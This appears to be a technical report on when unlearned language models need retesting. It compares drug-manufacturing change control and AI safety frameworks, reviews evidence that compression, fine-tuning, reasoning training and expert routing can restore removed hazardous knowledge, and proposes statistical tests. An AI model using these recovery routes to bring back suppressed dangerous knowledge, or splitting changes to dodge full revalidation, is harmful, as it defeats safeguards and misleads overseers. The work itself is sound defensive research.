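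It is more likely to let through changes that leave general scores the same, and unlearning can fail unnoticed after such changes. In the biography experiment, a benchmark of direct questions would not have shown how much more the smallest model retained about people who appeared often in its training data.

The benchmark condition also has no lower limit on scores. Zhuang and colleagues edited only the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE and left the experts unchanged, yet their version would easily satisfy the condition with the original model as the reference. A developer who knew how the edit worked would have to consider it under the third condition, but might wrongly conclude that the model was safer if they looked only at the scores.

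Read strictly, the Code closes part of this gap. It requires developers to run the benchmarks under its general evaluation rules, which include drawing out what a model can do by methods such as fine-tuning. A comparison made that way could expose suppressed knowledge. But developers may not put that much work into a benchmark the Code calls light.

The conditions don't clearly stop a developer from using each approved model as the reference for the next, so small increases in risk could add up over several generations. FDA's rules on tablet batches avoid this by always measuring changes from the original test batch.

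### The draft rules for AI in drug factories

Drug regulators have also proposed rules for AI models used in making medicines, for example to accept or reject products. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft that European regulators opened for consultation in July 2025, puts the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before the model is used. The manufacturer must document any change to these, including a change to the physical objects the model examines, and assess whether to retest the model. A decision not to retest must be "fully justified".

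This is the best of these triggers for the test case because it sets no threshold for capability, compute or anything else. Rounding the weights changes the model, so the developer would have to record the change and either test it or justify not testing it. The drawback is that every small change needs an evaluation, and a poor evaluation could still approve a change that should have failed.

The draft also sensibly requires the manufacturer to approve its acceptance criteria before testing, keep test data away from the people who train the model, and record how often it has used each test set. That record would help an unlearning developer who runs the same questions on each new model and gradually tunes the pipeline to them.

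Regulators had not adopted Annex 22 as of August 2026, according to the software company IntuitionLabs (2026). A European Medicines Agency (EMA) meeting summary (2026) says that the draft drew about 1,300 public comments and that the final text was expected by the end of 2026. The draft doesn't mention unlearning, and it excludes large language models from critical uses. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA is reconsidering that exclusion. Even if the exclusion changes, the annex will govern models that help to make drugs, so an unlearning developer could borrow its rule on change but wouldn't be bound by it.

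### Compute, capability gains and the calendar

AI companies have set their own triggers for re-testing in published safety frameworks, and the early versions used numerical thresholds. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for them after every twofold increase. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

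Later revisions changed or dropped some of these numbers. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold increase but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of accumulated improvements. In February 2025, Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold figure and promised to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its twofold figure with descriptions, such as a new frontier model, an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or a deployment change that makes the existing safety report inapplicable.

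The numerical triggers were easy to check, but they would have missed some failures even when the model got larger. In the LLaVA experiment, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters reversed NPO's result on both example acceptance criteria. If both models had been trained on the same amount of text, the larger one would have used only about 1.9 times as much compute, which is below all three thresholds. Training a model of the same size on a new corpus might not increase compute at all.

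Triggers based on capability gains fail the test case because they respond only when a model gets better at something. A developer could address this by tracking the target knowledge as a separate capability and measuring it with both direct questions and relearning tests, rather than relying on general benchmark scores. OpenAI's deployment trigger is more promising, because an old report on an unlearned model may no longer apply once customers can fine-tune the model, even though its weights haven't changed.

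Requirements based on elapsed time apply without anyone having to recognise a change or judge its importance. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, and the Code of Practice requires signatories to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. Signatories must also update the Model Report for their most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same. That exception is risky for unlearning, because a developer that hasn't looked for residual knowledge may believe that nothing has changed.

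Re-testing on a fixed schedule can also find problems late. If a harmful change is equally likely at any time of year, an annual audit finds it six months later on average. A company that offers the model only through its own interface can then withdraw the faulty version, but if it has published the weights, the audit comes too late to stop other people from getting copies.

An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own framework will pass a developer whose framework doesn't include relearning tests, even if the unlearning has failed. To catch such a failure, the auditor would have to try to recover the removed knowledge from the versions people use, including any quantized or fine-tuned ones.

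## Which changes should trigger revalidation?

Existing rules would miss many of the changes that can undo unlearning, so developers need another way to decide when to retest. The procedure below is a proposal that combines the logic of drug manufacturers' change control with the results of the unlearning experiments. No regulator is known to use anything like it.

The procedure assumes that every unlearned model takes the pipeline's routine acceptance tests before release, whatever has changed. The developer then has to decide how much testing to add, by asking up to three questions about each change:

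1. Does the change leave the pipeline as it was and keep the model inside the validated range? If so, the developer only records the change.
2. If not, could the change break removal through a known mechanism? If no such mechanism is known, the developer carries out a bridging study.
3. If there is one, would the routine tests notice the failure when run on the changed model? If they would, a bridging study aimed at that mechanism is enough. If they wouldn't, or if nobody knows, the developer carries out a full revalidation and adds a test that can detect the failure.

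In a bridging study, the developer runs the tests under the new conditions and compares the results, such as the recovery rate, with the old ones. In a full revalidation, the developer searches for the settings again, runs the pipeline several times and repeats every attack.

A change needs a bridging study even if there is no known mechanism by which it could undo unlearning, because researchers keep discovering new mechanisms. For example, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that rounding a model's weights to compress it can restore unlearned text. Before that, developers had little reason to consider compression a risk.

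### Compression

Developers often compress a model before release, usually by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels. With N bits, the distance between levels in a block of weights *w* is

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight in a block is 200, the quantization levels are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits, both values round to 0, so the change disappears, but at 8 bits they round to different levels.

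*QUAIL* (2026) describes the same effect for any change smaller than half the distance Δ between levels. Such a change can still survive rounding if the weight lies close to a boundary. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a small change δ moves a weight to another level with probability |δ|/Δ. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that typical unlearning changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between 4-bit levels. By this estimate, at least about 98% of weights round to the same value as before unlearning.

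Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. With the methods that also protect knowledge the model is meant to keep, models retained an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding the weights to 4 bits. In one case, unlearning reduced a model's score for reproducing the Harry Potter text from 99.8 to 13.0, and rounding raised it to 75.6. A model that had never trained on the books scored 14.3 before rounding and 13.6 after, so rounding had exposed knowledge the unlearned model still held. Rounding to 8 bits had little effect. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ, which are more sophisticated 4-bit methods, restored about as much knowledge as simple rounding did.

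A test of retained ability wouldn't have revealed the problem. On the news articles, rounding raised one NPO model's retained score from 38.6 to 48.2, because it also undid some of the damage from unlearning. Wang, Deng and colleagues also report that compression weakens forgetting more than it weakens general utility (*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, 2026).

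The effect of 4-bit rounding varies between models. Sadhu and colleagues tested unlearning of hazardous knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B, including a method that combined SimNPO with a step that avoids changes affecting retained text. In Qwen, this method reduced accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 53.7% to 33.3%, and rounding brought it back to 44.3%, recovering about half of the loss. In Llama, accuracy stayed at 30.0% after rounding, but the model was too damaged to recover much. Unlearning had already cut its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 60.3% to 29.7%, while Qwen's had fallen by less than three points.

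Sadhu and colleagues' own method, MANSU, edits only a few layers and enlarges each change until it crosses to another rounding level. Rounding then lowered the target score slightly in all eight combinations of model and target. But MANSU often left much of the knowledge in place. In Qwen, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell only from 80.3% to 61.7% before rounding.

Results for other methods are also mixed. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting mostly survived 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, while the method in *TULIP* (2026) withstood 8-bit rounding but weakened at 4 bits. The training text also matters. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that at 4 bits their method, MASC, held up well on Harry Potter, but its score for target knowledge on news articles rose from about 19 to 29.

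The smallest model in these studies has 1 billion parameters. *Does Routine Compression Undo LLM Unlearning? A Short Project* describes tests of three unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-1B, using TOFU's fictitious authors. It measures recovery as a share of what unlearning had removed:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{p_{\text{compressed}}-p_{\text{unlearned}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. After NPO, 4-bit rounding recovered just over 20%, and pruning, which set the smallest 20% of the weights to zero, recovered 42%. After either SimNPO or a method that trains refusals, recovery was at most 3% wherever the model still worked. In a check of 20 questions, neither compressed NPO model wrote out the forgotten facts.

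This experiment had only one run per condition, so the difference between rounding and pruning could be partly chance. NPO also started with more left to recover, because its model gave the correct answers a probability of 0.209, compared with 0.116 for a model that had never seen these authors. The low figure for SimNPO didn't carry over to Sadhu and colleagues' test of the method on Qwen-3-8B, where 4-bit rounding raised accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 27.0% to 40.3%, recovering about half of what the model had lost.

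Two compression procedures that are both called "4-bit" can affect unlearning differently. Khan and Sohel (*DurableUn*, 2026) unlearned TOFU authors from Llama-3-8B by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model already in 4-bit form. When they simulated rounding the adapter as well, accuracy on the forgotten material rose from 0.8% to 15.1% for gradient difference and from 2.8% to 26.2% for gradient ascent. When they instead merged the adapter into the model and rounded everything with standard software, accuracy did not recover. A developer therefore has to record the exact compression procedure as well as the number of bits.

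Khan and Sohel propose a criterion that fits a certificate well. It requires accuracy on the forget set to stay below a limit ε at every precision *p* in a declared list P:

$$\text{accuracy}\big(Q_p(\theta)\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }p\in P$$

$Q_p(\theta)$ denotes the model's weights after rounding to precision *p*. The criterion needs to be paired with a measure of retained ability. The paper's own method met the 5% limit at all precisions, but its accuracy on retained material was also only about 5%, compared with more than 50% for gradient ascent. The paper's 8-bit results also look unreliable. A model that had forgotten little after NPO answered 64% of the forgotten questions at full precision and 61% at 4 bits, but none at 8 bits.

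A bridging study, with no new unlearning run, is enough after compression because the routine tests can detect recovery if the developer runs them on the compressed model. A developer who publishes the weights should also test a 4-bit version, even without planning to release one, because anyone can make it.

### Reasoning training

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace, before its final answer. Developers can turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model by training it further, possibly after it has passed its unlearning tests. The trace might then reveal knowledge that the final answer leaves out, or the model might work out a removed fact from facts it still holds.

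In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied leaks in the reasoning traces of two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, after applying RMU. The models' final answers suggested that RMU had removed hazardous knowledge. However, when another language model read the 8B model's traces, it found that 19.7% added relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed towards the correct answer. This definition of a leak is broad, since it includes traces that only mention a related fact. They also tried making the model skip its reasoning, and discouraging words such as "wait" that prompt it to reconsider, but neither was enough to prevent leaks.

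Unlearning can also destroy a model's ability to reason. NPO reduced the 14B model's accuracy to zero on all three tests of difficult mathematics and science questions. If the acceptance test for retained ability checks only general knowledge, it could miss this loss.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, R²MU, pushes the model's internal representations of reasoning about the target towards random values and trains on mathematical reasoning to protect its other abilities. They reported much less leakage and good reasoning scores. Maccoby and Wang (2026) later tested R²MU on fictitious authors in *REDaCT* and found that the model broke down on 95–100% of questions about the forgotten ones, repeating fragments of text without finishing its trace or giving an answer. This model would pass a test that only counts leaked facts, so the acceptance tests should also check that the model finishes its answers.

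Maccoby and Wang's own method leaves the weights unchanged. A small classifier checks the trace sentence by sentence, and at the first leak the system discards the rest and adds a learned vector that steers the output towards "I don't know". This produced coherent refusals to every question about the forgotten authors, but, like GUARD-IT, the method suppresses the knowledge rather than removing it.

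Even perfect removal wouldn't prevent a model from working out a removed fact. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tested whether three models could rediscover 20 well-known algorithms after unlearning. Without hints, at least one model succeeded on 11 of them. Some of these successes may have come from memory, since 4–10% of answers to separate test questions still revealed knowledge of the algorithms. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), which covers three models and six unlearning methods, found that multi-step questions sometimes recovered removed facts more easily than direct questions did.

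These experiments applied unlearning to models that could already reason, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens when reasoning training comes afterwards. Reasoning training is also a form of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning alone can bring back suppressed knowledge. Tests designed for ordinary models don't cover reasoning traces, so they could miss a leak there. Adding reasoning training therefore calls for full revalidation. *CiPO* (2026) offers one suitable test, in which a second model scores each trace from 0 to 1 for how much it retains or hints at the removed fact. The developer should also test reasoning ability and add questions that require several steps of inference.

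### Random seeds and larger forget sets

A random seed determines the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Khan and Sohel ran SalUn, a method that changes only the weights most involved in the forget set, with three seeds. At its published settings, accuracy on the forgotten material after simulated 4-bit rounding was 4.4%, 5.5% and 5.6%. Under a 5% limit, the method passed once and failed twice. Rerunning the pipeline until one seed passed and reporting only that run would therefore give weak evidence, as would resampling a drug batch until it passed. A new seed falls inside the validated range only if the original validation used several seeds, and the developer should record every run.

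New hardware usually introduces small numerical differences. These probably affect an ordinary unlearning run about as much as a new seed does, although the experiments above did not test this. Exact replay is an exception because its guarantee depends on the type of hardware.

A larger forget set can make a fixed number of training steps too short. Khan and Sohel used 300 steps with four examples each, which covers 400 question-and-answer pairs about TOFU's fictional authors three times but a set of 889 news passages only about 1.3 times. With these settings, the three existing methods they tried on the news passages made the model forget very little, leaving accuracy at 47–48%. The passages were also longer and described real events, so fewer passes through the data may not be the only cause. The routine tests would easily catch this failure.

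### Responses to common changes

The table applies the procedure to the most likely changes. A size increase counts as moderate only if the developer has already validated at least three smaller models from the same family and the trend in their results predicts that the larger model will pass comfortably. Any other size increase counts as large.

| Change | What could go wrong | Evidence | Response |
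|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | One lucky run hides frequent failures | Direct, but from one method and three seeds | Record only if validation covered several seeds; otherwise bridging study |
| New hardware | Small numerical differences; exact replay no longer matches | Good for exact replay, little for other methods | Record only; full revalidation for exact replay |
| Moderate size increase | The edit is too weak or too strong | Mixed | Bridging study |
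| Large size increase | As above, and tests developed on small models may miss residual knowledge | Mixed, and sparse above 30 billion parameters | Full revalidation |
| New dense family | Settings no longer suit the model, and attacks succeed on one family but not another | Fairly good, from several methods | Full revalidation for the first model, bridging studies for later ones |
| Dense to mixture-of-experts | The router avoids experts that still hold the knowledge | Strong, up to 30 billion parameters | Full revalidation with a forced-expert test |
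| More target material in the corpus | Repetition and new wording leave more knowledge behind | Moderate, mostly from small or fine-tuned models | Bridging study; full revalidation if the forget set has to change |
| Larger forget set | Too little training on each item, or more damage to retained knowledge | Weak | Bridging study |
| Added reasoning training | Traces reveal the target, or the model works it out again | Direct for models that already reason, indirect for training added later | Full revalidation with tests of the trace |
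| Later fine-tuning | Even harmless text restores suppressed knowledge | Strong | Bridging study on the fine-tuned model |
| Compression | Rounding or pruning cancels small weight changes | Strong for 4-bit rounding, though it depends on the method; weak for pruning | Bridging study on each compressed version |

These responses are judgements, and better evidence could change any of them. For example, a developer whose validation already included 4-bit rounding would only need to record the rounding next time.

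### The three models in the running example

The developer in the running example has validated a pipeline for removing dangerous biological knowledge on a dense 8-billion-parameter model and now wants to use it on three other models.

**The dense 70-billion-parameter model needs full revalidation.** The developer has validated only one size, so it can't predict the result from a trend. The old unlearning strength and layer numbers may not suit the larger network. The relearning test may also miss residual knowledge at 70B if it uses the same number of training steps that exposes it at 8B.

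The developer can check the relearning test by training a copy of the 70B model to refuse questions about the target, then running the test on that copy. Yoon and colleagues found that models trained to refuse recovered nearly everything within a few steps of further training, faster than unlearned models did. If the test doesn't expose the copy's knowledge of the target, the test is too weak to use. Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, because refusal is easy to undo.

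Compression may also be riskier at this size. Sadhu and colleagues derived a limit on how far unlearning can move each weight without harming retained knowledge. If the method edits the same fraction of the network, the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters would reduce it to about a third (1/√8.75 ≈ 0.34), so rounding could erase more of the edit. They have not verified this above 8 billion parameters, but the possibility is a good reason to test the 70B model at the precision people will use.

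**The mixture-of-experts model also needs full revalidation,** whatever its size. The old pipeline has no step for the router, so the developer has to add one, along with the forced-expert test.

**The model with a new corpus needs a bridging study** if the old forget set still represents the target. Suppose the developer's records show that exposures to the target material rose from 3,200 to 12,000, mostly through forum discussions. The developer would run the old pipeline, test common and rare facts separately, and include sentence completions and a relearning test. If the model meets the criteria and its recovery rate is close to the old model's, the developer can extend the validated range to the new corpus. But if the model fails and the developer adds forum text to the forget set, both the model and the pipeline have changed. Full revalidation is then safer because the old results are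 a poor basis for comparison.

### Why there is no tenfold rule for model size

A rule that allowed, say, a tenfold increase in size without full revalidation would be easy to apply, but the right limit depends on how quickly results change with size and how comfortably the smaller model passed. Suppose that a model with N₀ parameters still gives q₀ percent of the target answers after unlearning, and that this rises by *b* percentage points each time the model doubles in size:

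$$q(N)=q_0+b\,\log_2\frac{N}{N_0}$$

If the acceptance limit is A and the developer keeps a margin *m* for random variation, the largest acceptable ratio between the two sizes is

$$r=2^{(A-q_0-m)/b}$$

With a limit of 30%, a starting value of 20% and a margin of 4 points, the result can rise by 6 points. If it rises by 2 points per doubling in model size, the developer can go up to eight times the original size. In the LLaVA experiment, however, the share of target answers left after NPO rose by about 14 points between 7B and 13B, or about 16 points per doubling. At that rate, the developer can go up to only 1.3 times the original size. On the Qwen2.5 models, forget scores hardly changed over a fourteenfold range, which would imply almost no limit on size. The size increase allowed by the same acceptance criterion can therefore vary widely, depending on which experiment the trend comes from.

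To justify a size ratio, researchers would have to apply one pipeline, with a fixed tuning rule, to several sizes in each of several model families. They would need repeated runs to estimate random variation, and relearning tests as well as direct questions. Some models would also have to fail, because if every model passed, researchers would know only that the limit is above the largest ratio tested. They should also predict the result for a larger model before testing it. A ratio supported by these tests would still apply only to that pipeline and similar targets.

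The number of parameters may not be the right measure of size. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it is almost four times as large as a dense 8B model by total parameters but less than half as large by parameters used per token. This is another reason to check whether the architecture has changed before considering size.

### Is a process certificate still worth having?

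If nearly every new model needs revalidation, the developer is arguably certifying individual models rather than the pipeline. This is largely true for a company whose next model is larger, uses a new architecture and training corpus, and reasons before it answers. The company could keep its forget data, thresholds and most of its tests, but would still have to show that the pipeline works on the new model.

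A process certificate is more useful when a developer releases many versions of one model. Suppose a company releases a base model, two compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Under the proposed procedure, it would do one full revalidation and five bridging studies instead of six full revalidations. Each full revalidation also extends the validated range. Once the company has validated three sizes in a family and found a reliable trend, the next size increase may need only a bridging study.

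The certificate also shows how often the pipeline fails, which a test of a single model can't. Anyone who relies on the pipeline for future models needs to know this. SalUn passed with one seed and failed with the other two, so a test of only the passing run would have made it look acceptable.

### Splitting a large change into small ones

A developer could also avoid full revalidation by making a large change in several steps. Five increases of 50% each would take a model from 8 billion to about 61 billion parameters. If each bridging study allowed the recovery rate to rise by 2 percentage points over the previous model, the total rise could reach 10 points without a single comparison failing. A developer that releases models often could do this without intending to evade the rules.

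The developer should therefore measure every change from the last model that passed full revalidation, just as tablet manufacturers measure batch size from the batch they originally tested. Call this the reference model. Two rules follow:

- If all the changes since the reference model would require full revalidation as a single change, the developer carries one out now.
- Each bridging study compares the new model with the reference model. Passing a bridging study doesn't make the new model the next reference.

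In the example, the recovery rate could then rise by a total of 2 points instead of 10. A developer who needs to exceed that limit would have to revalidate fully and justify the new result against the original acceptance criteria.

The developer should keep running totals for model size, exposures to the target material and training since unlearning, and list any changes in architecture and precision. Small changes of different kinds can also cause a failure together that none would cause alone. For example, a slightly larger model might pass at full precision and the old model might pass at 4 bits, but the larger model might fail at 4 bits because unlearning moved each of its weights less. The bridging study therefore has to test the model exactly as people will use it, with every change since the reference model in place.

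## How much testing does a revalidation need, and what should be monitored afterwards?

After choosing a bridging study or a full revalidation, a developer must decide how many questions to ask the model and how many times to run the pipeline. Neither number helps if the tests no longer measure the target knowledge. In the biography experiment, the gap between scores on direct questions and sentence completions widened as the models grew, so tests that worked on the validated model may miss knowledge in the next one. The developer should therefore check the tests before unlearning anything.

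### Checking the tests first

A laboratory that tests water for bacteria also tests a positive control, which is a sample it has deliberately contaminated. If that sample comes back clean, the test isn't working and the laboratory can't trust its other results. For unlearning, the new model can serve as its own positive control before the pipeline runs on it.

Suppose the model answers 70% of a set of four-option questions about dangerous biology correctly before unlearning and 27% afterwards. Guessing gives 25%, so the pipeline has removed or suppressed almost all the knowledge these questions can detect. If the model had scored only 31% beforehand, the same 27% would show very little, because the starting score was only six points above guessing.

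A model that scores poorly before unlearning may still have the knowledge. Its makers may have trained it to refuse such questions, or the test may use the wrong prompt format. The developer then has to fix the test, perhaps by using a version of the model from before refusal training, and should start unlearning only once the test detects the knowledge. Each test needs its own control, because sentence completions may detect knowledge that direct questions miss.

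Tests of retained knowledge need a control too. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless knowledge that unlearning had accidentally damaged. They wrote questions around keywords from the forget set, so a harmful text about mixing two chemicals might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. They also trained another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. They counted a question as evidence of damage only if the original model had answered it well.

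The unlearned models had lost little on standard benchmarks, but they gave the lowest-quality answers to up to 75.2% of the keyword questions and 98.7% of those from the automated search. The second figure overstates the damage an ordinary user would notice, because the search kept the questions that had produced gibberish. When Ko and colleagues added the affected questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, new gaps appeared elsewhere. A developer should therefore write some new questions for each model and keep a fixed set for comparing models.

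Comparisons of relearning are harder because two models rarely start from the same level of knowledge. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a scale that allows for this:

$$y_t=\frac{p_t-p_0}{p_{\text{before}}-p_0}$$

Here *p* is the average probability the model gives to the correct answers, measured before unlearning, immediately after it (p₀), and after *t* steps of relearning. If *p* falls from 0.80 to 0.10 and climbs back to 0.45, the model has recovered half of what it lost. In that experiment, the attacker trained the model on 40 of the 400 examples in the forget set, and the researchers averaged *y* over eight checkpoints up to step 64. The scale is unreliable if *p* was already low before unlearning, because the denominator is then close to zero.

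### Questions describe a model, runs describe a pipeline

To find out how often an unlearning pipeline fails, a developer has to run it repeatedly with new random seeds, because a different seed might produce a model that fails, as happened with SalUn. Testing one unlearned model with 4,000 questions can show quite precisely what that model retains, but not how models from other seeds would perform.

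If the pipeline fails in a share *f* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* runs without a failure:

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a pipeline passes all three of its test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. Ten passes out of ten lower that bound to 26%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 passes without a failure, and few developers will run a pipeline that many times on a model with 70 billion parameters.

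The scores contain more information than a list of passes. If they follow a normal distribution, five runs can support the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of runs would pass, provided the average is at least 4.2 standard deviations inside the limit. With a limit of 25%, an average of 12% and a standard deviation of 2 points would qualify, since 12 + 4.2 × 2 = 20.4, which is below 25.

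The assumption of normality is the weak point, because unlearning sometimes makes a model unusable and the spread of five ordinary runs does not reveal that risk. The developer could do five runs on the large model and many runs on a small one to look for rare failures of this kind.

### How much repeated runs vary

Chance enters twice, once when a developer trains the original model and again during unlearning. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separated the two. For each task, they trained 75 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, then ran each unlearning method ten times on every copy. If a researcher trains *I* models and performs *J* unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

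$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

The first σ² is the variance between trained models, and the second is the variance between runs on the same model. More unlearning runs reduce only the second term. Most published evaluations repeat the unlearning on a single trained model, so they do not reduce the first term.

For most methods in the study, the starting model affected results more than the unlearning seed did. With UNSIR, one of the less stable methods, accuracy on a removed class had a standard deviation of about 6.2 points between models and 4.8 between runs on the same model. Estimating that average accuracy to within one point would take about 184 trained models with three runs on each. Another method, Bad Teacher, would need about 12 models with four runs on each.

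Lanyon and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed budget. The best number of unlearning runs per model, before rounding up, is

$$J=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of training a model}}{\text{cost of an unlearning run}}}$$

If the two variances are equal and training costs nine times as much as unlearning, the researcher should do three runs per model.

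A developer with one 70-billion-parameter model can't train dozens of copies. Repeated unlearning runs on that model are enough to approve it, but predictions about the next model also need to account for variation between training runs. If a trend rests on three model sizes, each trained once, part of the difference between sizes is due to chance. With a standard deviation of 6.2 points between trained models, the difference between two models of the *same* size would have a standard deviation of almost 9 points. Lanyon and colleagues report that language models are also sensitive to the training seed, but their detailed estimates come from image models, so the figure for a large language model could be quite different.

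The language-model results are more reassuring about variation between unlearning seeds. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) tested its method on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that generate text by filling in masked words. Over three unlearning seeds on TOFU, the 8B model's overlap with the forgotten answers averaged 0.027, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The paper concludes that this behaviour comes from the method rather than a lucky run. That is fair for these two models, but the paper reports new seeds only for unlearning and evaluation, not for training the original models.

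Longer unlearning may be less repeatable. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), results for Qwen2.5-1.5B across four seeds stayed close for the first few steps and then spread apart. A larger model that needs stronger or longer unlearning may therefore need more runs.

Relearning results can also vary more between runs than ordinary test scores. *Contrastive Representation Shaping* added a component to SimNPO and compared the two versions over three seeds. The component improved the overall unlearning score by 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003. It reduced recovery in the relearning test by 0.101, but with a standard deviation of 0.032, about ten times as large. A developer who uses ordinary test scores to decide how many runs to do would do too few for the relearning test.

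Results also vary with the choice of examples in the forget set. *RULER* (2026) repeated its experiments with five forget sets on each of ten datasets. For one of its measures, the standard deviation reached 0.112 when the forget set had at most 12 records, but was no more than 0.015 with 1,000 or more. Requests to delete one person's data usually involve few records, so a pipeline that handles them needs validation on several forget sets.

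These results don't support using the same number of runs for every pipeline. A developer could reasonably start with five runs on each new model, calculate the standard deviation of every acceptance measure, and plan the rest of the study around the largest one.

### Showing that two results are close enough

In a bridging study, the developer wants to show that the pipeline works about as well on the new model as on the reference model. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it assumes no difference until the data show one. A developer who asked each model only ten questions would usually find no significant difference, even if one model's true accuracy were 20 points higher.

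An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the two results differ by at least some margin δ, and asks whether the data rule this out in both directions. The developer fixes the margin before testing. If both models answer a share *p* of the questions correctly, the number of questions for each model is

$$n=\frac{2p(1-p)\,(z_{0.95}+z_{0.90})^2}{\delta^2}$$

The first *z*, 1.645, corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent. The second, 1.282, gives an 80% chance of declaring them equivalent when they are equal, with the 20% risk of failing to do so split between the two directions. For accuracy near 27% and a margin of 3 points, the formula requires about 3,750 questions per model. The 400 questions in the TOFU forget set above are enough only for a margin of about 9 points.

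The questions also have to be independent. If the developer asks each question in ten different wordings, and the results for wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, then 3,750 answers give about as much information as 680 independent ones.

Putting the same questions to both models can reduce the number, because some questions are simply harder than others and that variation cancels out. What matters then is the share *d* of questions that exactly one of the models answers correctly:

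$$n=\frac{d\,(z_{0.95}+z_{0.90})^2}{\delta^2}$$

If *d* is 20%, about 1,900 questions are enough. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) also uses paired tests because both of its models answer the same questions. It used only one training seed, and it does not present resampled test questions as a measure of variation between seeds.

Pairing reduces the number of questions least when unlearning has worked well, because most correct answers are guesses when scores are near 27%. If the two models guess independently, *d* is about 39% and the number of questions needed returns to 3,750. A developer who worries only that the new model has kept more knowledge can use a one-sided test, which needs about 2,700 unpaired questions per model. Separate tests of general ability would then be needed to catch a model that scores low because it is broken.

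All of these figures concern two particular unlearned models. To compare how the pipeline performs on two original models, the developer has to run it several times on each. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, then by the same reasoning a margin of 3 points requires about eight runs on each model. A study with thousands of questions but only one run per model could therefore measure that run's score precisely and still misjudge the pipeline, because the run may have been lucky.

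The margin has to be chosen by judgment, because statistics can't determine it and unlearning has no equivalent of the clinical trials that could. One defensible choice is to cap it at the gap between the reference model's score and the acceptance limit. If the reference model scores 27% and the limit is 30%, the margin shouldn't exceed 3 points.

### What to record and when to investigate

After a model has passed, the developer moves on to what drug manufacturers call continued process verification. GMP News' *Regulatory Requirements for Ongoing/Continued Process Verification* describes an FDA warning letter to RLC Labs. The FDA wanted the company to monitor variation within and between batches, and to use data to trace the sources of that variation. An unlearning run is roughly equivalent to a batch. Results can vary within a run between topics or question formats, and between runs because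 of seeds, models or software.

For every run, including failed ones, the developer should keep:

- digital fingerprints of the original and unlearned weights, the code version, the forget and retain data, the seed and the hardware;
- the settings the tuning rule chose, the number of steps, the losses, and how far the weights in each layer moved;
- every test score before and after unlearning, separated by topic, format, and rare or common facts;
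- any later compression or fine-tuning, and which versions people can use.

A control chart plots one of these measures over time, with limits calculated from the pipeline's own past variation. When each run gives a single value, the usual limits are

$$\bar x\pm 2.66\,\overline{R}$$

where x̄ is the average value and R̄ the average difference between one value and the next. The factor 2.66 makes the limits about three standard deviations wide on each side. Suppose five runs give recovery scores of 12, 14, 11, 13 and 12%. Their average is 12.4 and the average difference is 2, so the limits are about 7 and 18.

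A sixth run with 19% would fall outside these limits. If the acceptance limit were 25%, the model could still pass, but the developer should find out what had changed. The developer should also investigate a score of 4%, because a broken model or a faulty test can look like excellent unlearning.

### The objection that there are too few runs

Statisticians usually want at least twenty results before they trust a control chart's limits. A developer who runs the pipeline on four models a year would need five years to collect that many, and by then the models would have little in common. The chart would mostly show differences between models, which would make its limits too wide to detect a fault.

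This objection is largely right for charts of final scores on large models. The developer can make the results more comparable by predicting each model's score in advance and plotting the difference between prediction and result, but this adds no data points.

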